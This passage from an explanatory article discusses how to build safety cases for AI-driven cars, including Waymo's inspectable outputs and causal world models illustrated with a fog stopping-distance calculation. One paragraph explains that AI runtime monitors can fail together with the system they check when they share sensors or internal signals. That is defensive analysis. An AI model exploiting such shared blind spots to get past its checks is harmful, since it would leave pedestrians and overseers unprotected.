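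Inspectable outputs have their own weaknesses. The parts of Waymo's model also exchange learned signals that people cannot read, so a correct list of objects does not fully explain why the car chose a path. The checking layer uses AI too, and the part of the model that generates paths also generates signals for validating them. If that part overlooks a pedestrian, both the path and the check could be wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that monitors can fail together with the system they protect if they share sensors or internal signals. Waymo calls the checking layer separate but hasn't explained how much it shares with the model.

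A developer can test a car directly for errors that happen once in a few thousand encounters, however its software is designed. Inspectable outputs matter more for failures too rare to test for, because they let engineers check parts of the system separately.

### Causal world models

A world model is an internal representation that a system uses to predict how its surroundings will change. Many recent driving models learn one from data. Jie Zou of the University of York argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026) that good predictions are not enough for a safety case, because a model can learn which things occur together without learning what causes what.

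Suppose crash records show no more collisions in fog than in clear weather, because human drivers slow down in fog. A predictive model trained on these records could learn that fog is harmless. The safety case needs to establish what would happen if the fog thickened and the car did not slow down.

Engineers can work this out with an explicit causal model. Fog reduces the distance at which the car detects a pedestrian, while higher speed increases the distance it needs to stop. With braking at 7 m/s² and a delay of half a second, a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If fog cuts the detection distance to 15 metres, the car cannot stop in time unless it slows to about 41 km/h. The developer can enforce that speed limit even if nobody can interpret the driving network.

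*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and four co-authors, 2026) proposes a formal version of this idea. Its models combine rules, probabilities and causal links to describe when a system can operate safely, in a form that both people and software can check. Engineers could use the same model to analyse hazards, derive requirements and design runtime monitors, which would keep these parts of the safety case consistent.

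So far, Zou and colleagues have illustrated the approach with driving examples, mainly for hazard analysis and requirements. For a real car, developers would still need evidence that the causal links are correct and that the car can reliably measure conditions such as visibility.

They would also have to include every important hazard. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that more accurate probabilities cannot reveal a hazard the model has no way to represent. A causal model of minor collisions might correctly recommend pulling over to clear the lane. But if it left out the possibility of a person trapped under the car, engineers using it would have missed the danger in the Cruise accident.
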